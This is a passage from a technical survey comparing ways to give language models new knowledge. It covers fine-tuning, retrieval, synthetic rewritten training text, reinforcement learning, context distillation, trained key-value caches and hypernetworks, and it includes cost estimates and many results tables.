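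The equation holds for a model of any size, but these figures probably don't apply to current models. GPT-6 Astra can retrieve items from nearly a million tokens, so its decoding loss on simple questions is presumably small and fine-tuning has less to add. Chlon and Huang also provide a statistical test for choosing between the routes, which needs only the probabilities each model assigns to the answers to held-out questions. In 64,000 trials on GPT-2, the test picked the better route 61,948 times and the worse one 4 times, and reached no decision in the rest.

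### Cost per question and cost of training

If training costs $F$ once and the extra prompt text adds $c$ to the cost of each question, training is cheaper after $F/c$ questions.

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so putting a 200,000-token manual in the prompt adds $2 to the cost of each question at the standard rate. If a search program picks out 2,000 relevant tokens to use instead, they add 2 cents.

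One pass of full fine-tuning takes about three times as much computation as reading the same text, because it also involves calculating how to change the weights. Training for five epochs on the manual and ten rewordings of it takes 55 passes, or about as much computation as reading the manual 165 times. By this rough count, if the model would otherwise reread the whole manual for every question, training saves computation after about 165 questions. If it would otherwise read only 2,000 retrieved tokens per question, that number rises to about 16,500.

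This count leaves out writing the rewordings and checking the trained model for forgetting. It also assumes that the model processes the whole manual again for every question. In practice, the software can keep the manual's key-value cache, sometimes in compressed form, and reuse it. OpenAI has separate prices for writing and reading such a cache. Reuse can greatly delay the break-even point, and frequent changes to the manual have a similar effect because each new version may need another training run.

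## Training on rewritten and self-generated text

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a language model write down what followed from the facts in its prompt and adding these inferences to the training data. Other researchers have applied the same idea to news, books and all of Wikipedia, so that the trained model has less to infer from memory.

### How rewriting helps without adding facts

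*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) explains the benefit with a simple mathematical model. Suppose some documents mention $V$ entities (people, places or ideas), and each entity has on average $\lambda$ stated relations leading to others. A model trained on the documents memorises these relations but infers no others. A language model with the documents in its prompt repeatedly picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from the first to the second, the model writes a text that relates the first directly to every entity on the chain. Otherwise it writes nothing.

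As the generated text accumulates, the share of pairs that a trained model knows approaches roughly

$$(1-\rho)^2,\quad\text{where }\rho=e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

and $\rho$ is the smallest solution. With 1,000 entities and $\lambda=2$, the documents state only 0.2% of all possible pairs, but $\rho$ is about 0.20, so chains connect about 63% of them. Training on the generated text can therefore teach the model about 300 times as many relations as the documents state, and every one of them follows from the documents. The other 37% remain out of reach however much text the language model writes.

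Real language models have also learned facts that aren't in the documents, and some methods deliberately use them. One is deductive closure training, which Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues tested on Llama-2-7B in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. To teach the model a new fact, they put the fact in its prompt and asked it for implications and contradictions. They discarded statements that conflicted with the fact and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For example, from the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom, the model can generate the implication that country music and the steam train come from the same country. The information about the steam train comes from the model's earlier training.

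On multi-hop questions about 10 changed facts, plain fine-tuning scored 0.7%, a retrieval method scored 15.3%, and the best version of this method scored 41.7%. With 1,000 changed facts, the scores were 4.1%, 11.4% and 15.4%, respectively. The method also helped with reversal. After training on who a celebrity's parent was, the model named the child 48.3% of the time, up from 2.2%. On reversed descriptions, the method scored at most 15.7%, so a general request for implications often doesn't produce the reversed fact.

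### Learning from invented news

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared several kinds of self-generated text on the same facts. They wrote 75 short news items, 15 in each of five domains, and five multiple-choice questions about each item, for a total of 375. The questions ask about consequences of the news:

| Domain | News | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ is $(x+y)\cdot y$ | What is the addiplication of 3 and 4? |
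| Coding | The NumPy library now accepts "dim" as another name for "axis" | What does this code, which uses "dim", print? |
| Discoveries | An astrophysicist has found a Morse-code signal from an alien civilisation | Are we alone in the universe? |
| Leaderboards | Andres Patel has run 100 m in 9.50 seconds | Who is the fastest man over 100 m? |
| Events | Donald Trump has launched a cryptocurrency | Could a US president plausibly launch a meme coin? |

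Park and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Models with at least three billion weights answered well with the news in the prompt, while the two smallest struggled even then. For plain fine-tuning, they used LoRA to train the models to state the news when given requests such as "Tell me more about addiplication". After this training, the larger models did far worse than they had with the news in the prompt.

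Each model then wrote its own training text, with the news in its prompt. Park and colleagues compared three kinds, with 1,024 training conversations for each news item:

- *Paraphrases* restate the news in other words.
- *Implications* are paragraphs about its consequences.
- *Self-QA* consists of questions and answers. The model first writes questions about the news. In a separate conversation, again with the news in its prompt, it answers them step by step as if it had known the news all along.

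Self-QA consistently worked best. It brought the larger models close to their in-context accuracy in mathematics and coding, but a clear gap remained in the other three domains.

Self-QA may have helped so much in mathematics because a paraphrase of a formula is nearly the same formula, whereas a question makes the model apply it to numbers. Cook and colleagues similarly found that models had to practise running code before they could use functions they had memorised. Self-QA also had an advantage because its generated answers had much the same format as the test, which asked for reasoning followed by an answer.

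Park and colleagues report the best of 11 scores taken during each training run, which makes fine-tuning look slightly better than it is. By the end of training, the accuracy of plain fine-tuning had nearly always dropped to zero.

They also trained each model on questions and answers written by models of all the other sizes. For good results, both the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it had to be capable enough, but a large model trained on a smaller model's text could outperform the smaller model.

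### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues found that including the original news in each training example, before the generated question and answer, removed almost all of the benefit. This happened for every kind of generated text and every size of model they tested. They call the effect contextual shadowing.

Their explanation also accounts for the benefit of splitting documents into sentences. In a whole document, the earlier text reveals the answer, so training has little left to correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer, 28, a probability of 0.95 with the definition of addiplication in view and 0.25 without it. The loss is 0.05 with the definition and 1.39 without it. Training raises the right answer's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.05 with the definition and 0.75 without it, so the increase is a fifteenth as large when the definition is in view.

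Textbooks and scientific papers usually define a term before they use it, so the same thing could happen in ordinary continued pretraining. But whether to include the document depends on what the model should learn. Bornschein and colleagues got better results by leaving worked examples in the training prompts, because their models also had such examples in the prompt at test time.

Training on the news could also make a model worse at using it in context. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, accuracy with the news in the prompt fell at some point while accuracy without it rose. They call this the curse of overexposure. Longer training often reversed it, and they didn't identify the cause. Soudani and colleagues found a similar effect when they fully fine-tuned StableLM2 on short questions and answers.

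### From a million tokens to a trillion

A book has many more implications than a news item of one or two sentences. Yang and colleagues generated text about 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, from a reading test called QuALITY. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the important entities in a text. The model is then given the text again with two or three of these entities and writes about how they are related. Even a short list contains many pairs and triples, so the method can produce a lot of text without repetition.

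GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens in this way, 350 times the length of the originals. After continued pretraining on them, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of 4,609 four-option questions about the texts correctly, up from 39.5%. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the texts. Training on the original texts alone lowered Llama's score. Training on paraphrases raised it, but the gains levelled off much sooner.

Active Reading, from Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, leaves the choice of rewriting method to the model. For each document, the model first suggests ways to study it, such as arranging a historical period on a timeline, and then carries out each suggestion. Lin and colleagues used it to produce about four billion words from the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 obscure questions, more than a million words per question. They compared it with other ways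 of training Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, with a description of the kind of test | 66.3% |

Recall fell substantially when the researchers added the same kind of text about other Wikipedia pages, even though the total still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. A higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored it. They then generated a trillion tokens from six million articles and trained an 8B model for four passes on these tokens and an equal amount of ordinary text. The trained model scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, from which the 3,449 questions come, compared with 7.3% for the original model and 17.1% for a Llama model with 405 billion weights. The gain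 is large for a small model, but the score is far below what the method achieved when the training text was only about the tested pages.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, replaced these two-stage methods with seven fixed prompts. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions and answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The results were:

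| Source text | Generated tokens | Trained model | Before | After | EntiGraph | Active Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Wikipedia passages | 120 million | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 91.3% | – | 90.3% |
| The 265 QuALITY texts | 455 million | Llama 3 8B | 39.3% | 57.0% | 56.2% | 51.8% |
| 609 articles, multi-hop questions | 15 million | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| 609 articles, multi-hop questions | 15 million | Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 84.4% |

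Some of these leads are tiny. The one on the Wikipedia passages is 10 of 974 questions, and the one over EntiGraph on QuALITY is less than a percentage point. The safer conclusion is that seven sensible prompts work about as well as a more elaborate procedure. Variety still matters, since no single prompt did as well as all seven together when the amount of text was the same.

### Does retrieval still help?

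Yang and colleagues compared their trained model with RAG. Untrained Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% with retrieved passages, about four points more than the trained model without them. Training alone therefore gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval alone gave. The trained model with retrieval scored 62.6%, which was six points more than it scored without retrieval but only two more than the untrained model with retrieval. Retrieval was hard to match in this test because the search program found the right text for 99.6% of the questions.

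Lin and colleagues put the right documents directly in the prompt instead of testing a search program. On the Wikipedia questions, this gave the untrained 8B model 65.9%, about the same as Active Reading. But the 8B model made poor use of the documents, since a 70B model with instruction training scored 90.6% with the same ones. On questions about companies' financial reports, the untrained 8B model scored 44.4% with the documents, while Active Reading reached 26.8%. Tang and colleagues also supplied the right passages without a search. On the 200 Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered one more question correctly with the passages in its prompt than it did after training.

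The best evidence that training can beat RAG comes from Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They first gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 700 million tokens of paraphrases, EntiGraph text, Active Reading text or questions and answers about QuALITY. Each method levelled off below RAG. They then mixed questions and answers with Active Reading documents in equal parts, and told the writing model to focus each document on a particular question. Accuracy now kept rising with the amount of text. They repeated the experiment on medical records and financial reports:

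| Source text | Model | RAG, no training | Training | Training and RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

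Training beat RAG in five of the six cases, mostly by a few points, and adding retrieval improved the trained model in all six. So even after training on hundreds of rewritten versions of a text, these models benefited from having the relevant part in their prompts.

Han and colleagues think that a model learns facts from documents and learns how to recall them from questions and answers. As evidence, they found that adding questions about the unrelated medical records made the same amount of text about the QuALITY stories more effective. Questions about the stories helped even more, so the model also learned some facts from those questions.

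### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods train a model to reproduce text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model writes itself. A common version, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and gives each a reward $R_i$. In its simplest form, the strength of the update for an answer depends on how far its reward is above the average of the $n$ answers:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j$$

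This fails for unfamiliar facts. If all eight attempts are wrong but each earns 0.5 for correct formatting, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a ninth answer, which the same model wrote earlier with the document in its prompt. If that answer earns 2, the average is 0.67 and its $A_i$ is 1.33, so training makes the model more likely to produce it. As the model's own attempts improve, the average rises and this effect weakens.

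Their full method, GRIN, starts with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers about single sentences. The reinforcement learning then uses questions about whole documents, and the model has to recall relevant facts before it answers. They tested Qwen3-4B on 776 documents containing information it didn't know:

| Method | Single facts | Several facts at once | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
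| Right document in the prompt | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 49.3% |
| RAG | 69.5% | 11.3% | 39.3% | 40.0% |
| Best earlier training method | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 24.3% |
| GRIN's data, fine-tuning only | 27.6% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| GRIN | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% | 35.1% |

GRIN recalled single facts no better than the best earlier method, but it was far better at using them. Fine-tuning on the same questions and answers didn't produce this improvement, so it came from the reinforcement learning rather than the data. The earlier methods were still worse at using facts after up to 50 epochs of training.

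RAG still had the higher average on these documents. On 252 others, which contradicted what the model had already learned, GRIN averaged 43.7% and RAG 38.6%. RAG did especially badly on questions that needed several facts. Those facts could be spread across documents, but RAG's search returned only three results. Even with the right document in the prompt, the untrained Qwen3-4B did badly on such questions, while a small Gemini model answered 93% to 100% of them correctly. GRIN therefore beat a version of RAG whose model was weak at using retrieved documents, and RAG might do better with a stronger model. On the contradictory documents, GRIN's lead over the best earlier training method shrank from 19 points to three when Hou and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B.

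Reinforcement learning can also be used to train the model that writes the training text. SEAL, a method that Tang and colleagues compared with their own, rewards this model when its text improves the accuracy of the model trained on it. SEAL did best with small amounts of text, but its output became repetitive. With 120 million tokens, it reached 74.2% on the Wikipedia passages, compared with 86.9% for simple paraphrasing.

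### The cost of generating and training

Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six. If a model with $M$ weights writes $D$ tokens and a model with $N$ weights trains on them, the total is

$$C\approx 2MD+6ND$$

In Han and colleagues' most compute-intensive run, a 70B model wrote 700 million tokens for an 8B model, which comes to $1.3\times10^{20}$ operations. They estimate that this would take 18.5 hours on a single H100 chip, but they assume the chip runs at peak speed and leave out the compute needed to read the source text for each new document. A real run would take several times longer, though most companies could still afford it.

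For comparison, an 8B model needs about $3.2\times10^{13}$ operations to read 2,000 retrieved tokens. Training would therefore save computation only after about four million questions, and only if the trained model worked without retrieval. Larger models need less generated text to match RAG. Han and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 14B would match it on QuALITY after training on generated text 102 times as long as the originals, while the 1.7B model would need text 813 times as long.

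Reinforcement learning takes additional compute because the model must write new answers throughout training. Hou and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and warn that, for the largest models, this could take nearly as much compute as retraining from scratch.

### Errors and uneven coverage

A model that writes training text can make mistakes, and the trained model may learn them as facts. Keeping the source in the writing model's prompt reduces the risk, and Tang and colleagues also instruct it to stick strictly to the source. Akyürek and colleagues tested a check on statements that Llama-2-7B generated without a source. The model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and a program kept the most probable set of statements that didn't contradict each other. Training on that set raised accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%, compared with 77.5% without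 the check. But a consistent set of statements can still be false, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method may reinforce errors that their tests didn't catch.

Even accurate text can mislead a model if it covers some points much more than others. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an article about short-term and long-term risks of AI. The model that wrote the training questions produced several about the short-term risks but only one about the long-term ones. Models trained on such questions tended to answer with short-term risks when asked about long-term ones, even with the right passage in the prompt.

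When retrieval succeeded, Mistral 7B's accuracy on 10 QuALITY articles was 82.3%. Two methods of training on generated questions lowered this to 68.0% and 59.0%, though both raised the model's overall accuracy with RAG on a technical manual. Bhushan and colleagues instead trained the base version of Mistral on the full documents and a smaller set of questions, then added the resulting change in weights to the instruction-trained version. This model's accuracy on the QuALITY articles was 83.9% when retrieval succeeded.

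### Questions that resemble the test

If a model writes thousands of questions about a document, some will probably match the test questions. A high score may then come from remembering answers rather than inferring them, as it may with the augmented data of Lampinen and colleagues.

To check how much such overlap could explain, Lin and colleagues measured how often the generated text contained the answers to 100 test questions. Generated questions and answers contained the answers to slightly more of the test questions than Active Reading's text did, but training on them worked less well, possibly because Active Reading's text was more varied. Telling the model that wrote the text what kind of test to expect added three points on the Wikipedia questions but lowered the score on the financial reports.

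Park and colleagues wrote nearly all their test questions by hand, after finding that questions written by OpenAI's models gave away answers or made no sense without the news. This makes their results less likely to depend on similar phrasing in the training text and the test questions. But with 1,024 training conversations about a one-line definition, some would probably still closely resemble the test questions.

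## Compressing a document into weights or a cache

Context distillation trains a model to make the same predictions without a document in its prompt as it makes with the document there. This training uses the probabilities of all the possible tokens at each step, whereas fine-tuning on an answer that the model wrote with the document in its prompt uses only the tokens that the model picked.

### Context distillation step by step

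The model with the document is called the teacher and the copy without it is called the student. They start with identical weights.

1. Put the document $c$ in the prompt and have the model write a question $q$ and an answer $a$.
2. Run the teacher over the document, question and answer, and save its probabilities at each token of the answer.
3. Run the student over the question and answer alone, and record its probabilities at the same places.
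4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, which stay fixed.
5. Repeat this with many questions, then discard the document.

The training program measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v\in V}P_T(v\mid c,q,a_{<i})\,\log\frac{P_T(v\mid c,q,a_{<i})}{P_S(v\mid q,a_{<i})}$$

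$P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $V$ is the vocabulary, $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $a_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. The loss is zero only if the student's predictions exactly match those the teacher makes when given the document.

Suppose the question is who directed "A Journey Through Time", and only three tokens could begin the answer. These figures are made up:

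| First token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Daphne | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| It | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The divergence at this position is about 2.6, because the student gives "Daphne" a low probability. Suppose the sampled answer is "The director is Daphne Barrington". Ordinary fine-tuning on that answer would make "Daphne" less probable as the first token and "The" more probable, although the student already gives "The" too much probability. Distillation raises the probability of "Daphne" and lowers that of "The", whichever answer the model sampled.

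### From instructions to documents

Early work used the method mainly to change how a model behaves. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) moved instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning from the prompt into the weights. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs through Distillation* (Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2023) applied distillation to new knowledge. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää and colleagues) used it on ordinary documents and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the same questions.

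They tested it on about 200 documents from each of four sources, with 1,000 questions per source. The model wrote 30 training questions for every test question, without access to the test questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
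| Context distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| RAG, no training | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| Context distillation and RAG | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 77.8 |

Distillation beat supervised fine-tuning by five to ten points and came close to RAG. Distillation with 20 training questions per test question did as well as supervised fine-tuning with roughly ten times as many.

This is partly because mistakes in the training answers do less harm. Kujanpää and colleagues sampled answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so some answers contained mistakes. The student doesn't learn to copy these mistakes, because its target at each position is the teacher's prediction of the next token. Supervised fine-tuning on such answers lowered the Reddit score from 69.8% to 64.1%.

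They also softened both sets of probabilities before comparing them. At a temperature of 2, the training program takes the square root of each probability and rescales them to sum to one, which turns 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Unlikely tokens then count for more, so the student also learns which answers the teacher avoids. Without the softening, scores fell by one to two points.

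The 8B student did worse on three of the four sources when its teacher was a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, perhaps because some of its training went into imitating that model's style.

Distillation still trailed RAG on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two paragraphs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 53.0% with no new information, 68.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 73.7% after distillation and 79.5% with RAG. Each training question had covered a single paragraph, so the student was not trained to combine facts from different paragraphs.

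### Whose answers to train on

In many other uses of distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher corrects them token by token, which gives the student practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, for injecting documents, this method worked worse than training on the teacher's answers on both question sets it used. For example, a student that has never learned about Barrington will hardly ever write "Daphne", so it gets little practice at writing "Barrington" after it. The proposed remedy switches to the teacher's tokens only where the document changes the predictions a lot.

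A better score after this kind of training may not come from new knowledge. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), students improved substantially even when the teacher's prompt contained only general instructions on how to behave, sometimes more than when the teacher had the correct solutions. Tests on documents that the model can't already answer questions about are therefore more informative than tests on familiar subjects.

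A teacher can also learn to write more useful answers. In *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes several sets of answers about a document. The method trains a separate student adapter on each set and rewards the teacher according to how well each student answers new questions.

### Trained caches

The student can store the document in a small key-value cache instead of in its weights. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train such a cache and keep the model's weights fixed. At each layer, the cache holds $p$ keys and $p$ values, as if the prompt were $p$ tokens long, but training can set these vectors to anything. The tokens of a question attend to them as they would to a real prompt.

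A Cartridge therefore combines the two routes. Training sets the numbers that store the information, as in fine-tuning, but the model accesses them through attention, as it does with a prompt.

With a Cartridge trained to predict the document's own text, the model could recite the document almost perfectly from a cache 107 times smaller than usual, but it did badly on other kinds of question. Eyuboglu and colleagues then had the model write questions and answers about short pieces of the document, and trained the cache on these by context distillation. In translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, distillation scored 33.5 for overlap with the correct translation, while next-token training on the same generated text scored 24.9.

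With enough training, Cartridges performed as well as putting the documents in the prompt and used 38.6 times less memory on average. The tests used Llama models with three and eight billion weights and document collections of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. The longest, a Kalamang textbook, far exceeded the larger model's window of 128,000 tokens. A Cartridge trained on the whole book did about as well as a prompt containing a 60,000-token selection, from which people had removed material irrelevant to translation.

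The cache's initial values strongly affect accuracy after training. On questions about patient records, accuracy was 29.9% when the cache started as random numbers, 51.3% when it started with the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3% when it started with those of the document's first $p$ tokens. So training seems to work best when it starts from vectors like those the model already attends to.

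Training a Cartridge takes a lot of compute. For the 8B model, training one that performed as well as having the document in the prompt took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, so the method suits documents that many people will ask about.

### Turning a document into weights in one pass

Another way to reduce the computation is to train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to convert any document into a LoRA update. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained one with 309 million weights on about 3.2 million passages. The language model reads a document, and the hypernetwork turns the model's internal vectors into the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ for each layer. Training minimises the KL divergence above but updates only the hypernetwork's weights. Once trained, the hypernetwork converts a new document in less than a second.

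Charakorn and colleagues compared it with ordinary context distillation, which took about one to ten minutes per document. The scores are for Gemma-2-2B, as percentages of its score with the text in the prompt. They shortened any text that was too long for the prompt. For the last column, they distilled the document using the test question.

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distilled on generated questions | Distilled on the test question |
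|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short passages | 87% | 65% | 99% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| MultiFieldQA | 48% | 53% | 104% |
| QASPER, research papers | 53% | 48% | 95% |

The SQuAD figures come from 100 questions. On the full test, Doc-to-LoRA kept 82.5% of the in-context score, but it kept only about half on two of the three tests with long documents.

The method in the last column isn't usable, since nobody knows the questions in advance, but it shows that a small LoRA update can hold the answer to any one question. The difficulty is storing a document so that the model can answer questions nobody anticipated.

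The updates also worsened the model's answers to unrelated questions. When Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork only the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the SQuAD questions, the model's score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. They think the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about its document, because every question in training was.

Doc-to-LoRA produces each layer's matrices separately. CLIK, a method that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, introduced in October 2026, produces them together, so that changes to one layer can take account of changes to others. They compared it with Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, another hypernetwork, after retraining both on CLIK's data. All three worked with Qwen3-4B:

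| What the model received | Average F1 on six question sets | Accuracy on invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 | 1.3% |
| Weights from Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 44.9% |
| Weights from SHINE | 21.2 | 54.6% |
| Weights from CLIK | 30.0 | 67.4% |
| The text in its prompt | 50.4 | 91.4% |

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and it penalises extra words. Doc-to-LoRA scored lower than the model given no information because its answers were too long. On SQuAD they contained 79% of the words in the correct answers, not far below the 90% with the text in the prompt, but only 20% of the words it wrote were in the correct answers. The invented facts are a better test of what the weights contain, and on those CLIK still scored 24 points lower than putting the facts in the prompt.

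Combining facts was again the hardest task. CLIK scored 28.7 on HotpotQA, compared with 65.2 for putting the text in the prompt. On SQuAD, it scored 46.3, compared with 71.1.

Zhong and colleagues also tried SnapKV, which keeps the most useful 256 tokens' worth of the ordinary cache. It averaged 39.4, nine points more than CLIK, while using slightly less space. But SnapKV chooses what to keep after it has the question, a big advantage over a method that has to store the document in advance.

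Hypernetworks now work with much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes one for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With the generated weights, the model predicted 84.9% of the next tokens in new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without them. This only measures how well the model predicts each token when given the correct text before it. The hypernetwork has yet to be tested on answering questions, and the Cartridge trained to recite its document shows how different that ability can be from continuing the text.

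Larger models may get more out of hypernetworks than out of fine-tuning. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained hypernetworks for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on questions built from a database of facts. They found that the loss $\mathcal{L}$ fell roughly as a power of the model's size $T$:

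$$\mathcal{L}=aT^{-b}$$

For reworded questions from subjects left out of training, $b$ was 0.107 with a hypernetwork, 0.083 with LoRA and 0.069 with full fine-tuning. A model ten times larger would have a loss 22% lower with the hypernetwork, 17% lower with LoRA and 15% lower with full fine-tuning. On subjects included in training, LoRA and full fine-tuning improved slightly faster with model size than the hypernetwork did.

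These figures describe how quickly each method improves, not which has the lower loss at a given size. The study also didn't test putting the facts in the prompt. The paper is inconsistent about whether the hypernetwork received the relevant facts at test time. If it did, it had an advantage over the fine-tuned models that has nothing to do with generalisation.

### One set of training data, five places to store it

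In these experiments, the training data or the model usually changed along with where the information was stored. Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, used the same training for each storage method. They had GPT-OSS 120B write questions about documents from five datasets, and Qwen3-8B answer them with the document in its prompt. They then used these answers and the KL loss to train either a Cartridge, a LoRA update, small added layers called MLP adapters, or all of the model's weights.

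They also tested compaction, which doesn't need this training. It computes the document's ordinary cache and looks for a smaller set of keys and values that would receive and pass on attention in much the same way. Both Cartridges and compacted caches were half the size of the full cache. These are the scores when the model had the right document in each form:

| Storage | Patient records | Stories and articles | Research papers | Financial reports | Technical support | Average |
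|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Text in the prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Compacted cache | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Cartridge | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| MLP adapters | 74.8 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

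Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues separately measured the effect of the training objective. LoRA trained to predict the next token of the same answers averaged 60.9, almost 13 points below the prompt. Distillation raised this by nearly four points, and storing the information in a Cartridge instead of LoRA added another six, which left a gap of three. On this model, the training objective therefore explains part of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning, but where the information is stored explains more.

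The Cartridge kept its advantage over LoRA when the two took up equal space, and larger LoRA updates stopped helping after a point, so the advantage didn't come from size. A more likely reason is that Qwen3-8B learned to use keys and values during pretraining, so a Cartridge can supply information in a form the model can already use.

LoRA and the prompt differed most on financial reports, by nearly 18 points. The questions about these reports require the model to find exact figures in text and tables and put them into a formula. On technical support questions, every method came within about two points of the prompt.

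The stories and articles come from the QuALITY reading test. In an earlier study, Han and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B that scored 70.1% on this test, narrowly beating RAG. Qwen3-8B scored 82.5% here with the whole of the right text in its prompt. The two studies used different selections of texts and different settings, but a trained model that beats RAG may still score far below what it could with the right document in its prompt.

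Compaction scored almost as well as the prompt when it halved the cache, but much worse when the cache had to be far smaller. On financial reports, its score fell from 66.4 to 19.3 when the cache was a twentieth of the full size. Cartridges worked better at small sizes. On patient records, a Cartridge a hundredth of the full size scored 77.3, while a compacted cache of that size scored 46.5.

### Several documents at once

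In practice, a search may return several documents, only one of which has the answer. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore stored each document separately, as a cache or a LoRA update. For each question, they concatenated the caches or averaged the LoRA updates.

On the technical support questions, LoRA scored 57.4 with one retrieved document and 23.5 with three, barely more than with none. On the financial reports, it fell from 34.5 to 4.9. Three other ways of merging the updates did no better. Compacted caches also combined badly, dropping from 65.4 with one retrieved passage to 26.4 with ten on the technical support questions. Cartridges stayed at about 71 on the same questions, and on patient records they rose from 70.8 to 83.2 because a longer list of results was more likely to include the right document.

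A merged LoRA update applies the changes from every document to every question. With separate caches, the model can in principle attend mostly to the relevant one, much as it does with passages in a prompt, though the failure of compaction shows that this doesn't always happen.

The Cartridges also had an advantage because they were trained for this test with a method designed to make them work together, whereas nobody had trained the LoRA updates to be merged. Such training might help LoRA updates too. Charakorn and colleagues trained Doc-to-LoRA to combine updates from up to eight pieces of a text, and it could then combine updates from about 40 pieces and still find a number hidden in one of them, though this is a far easier task than answering questions about financial reports.

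Training one LoRA update on all the documents together avoids merging. With three retrieved documents, this scored 40.0 on technical support and 13.0 on financial reports. Both scores are higher than with merged updates but well below those of Cartridges.

### Forgetting, and a second model

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested whether storing documents affected the model's mathematics, programming, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. Cartridges lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 6% on average, and its programming score by 16 points when the cache was very small. Compaction and LoRA caused almost no loss, while full fine-tuning caused severe loss. The researchers suggest that LoRA protects the model's other abilities by restricting the change in weights to a low rank.

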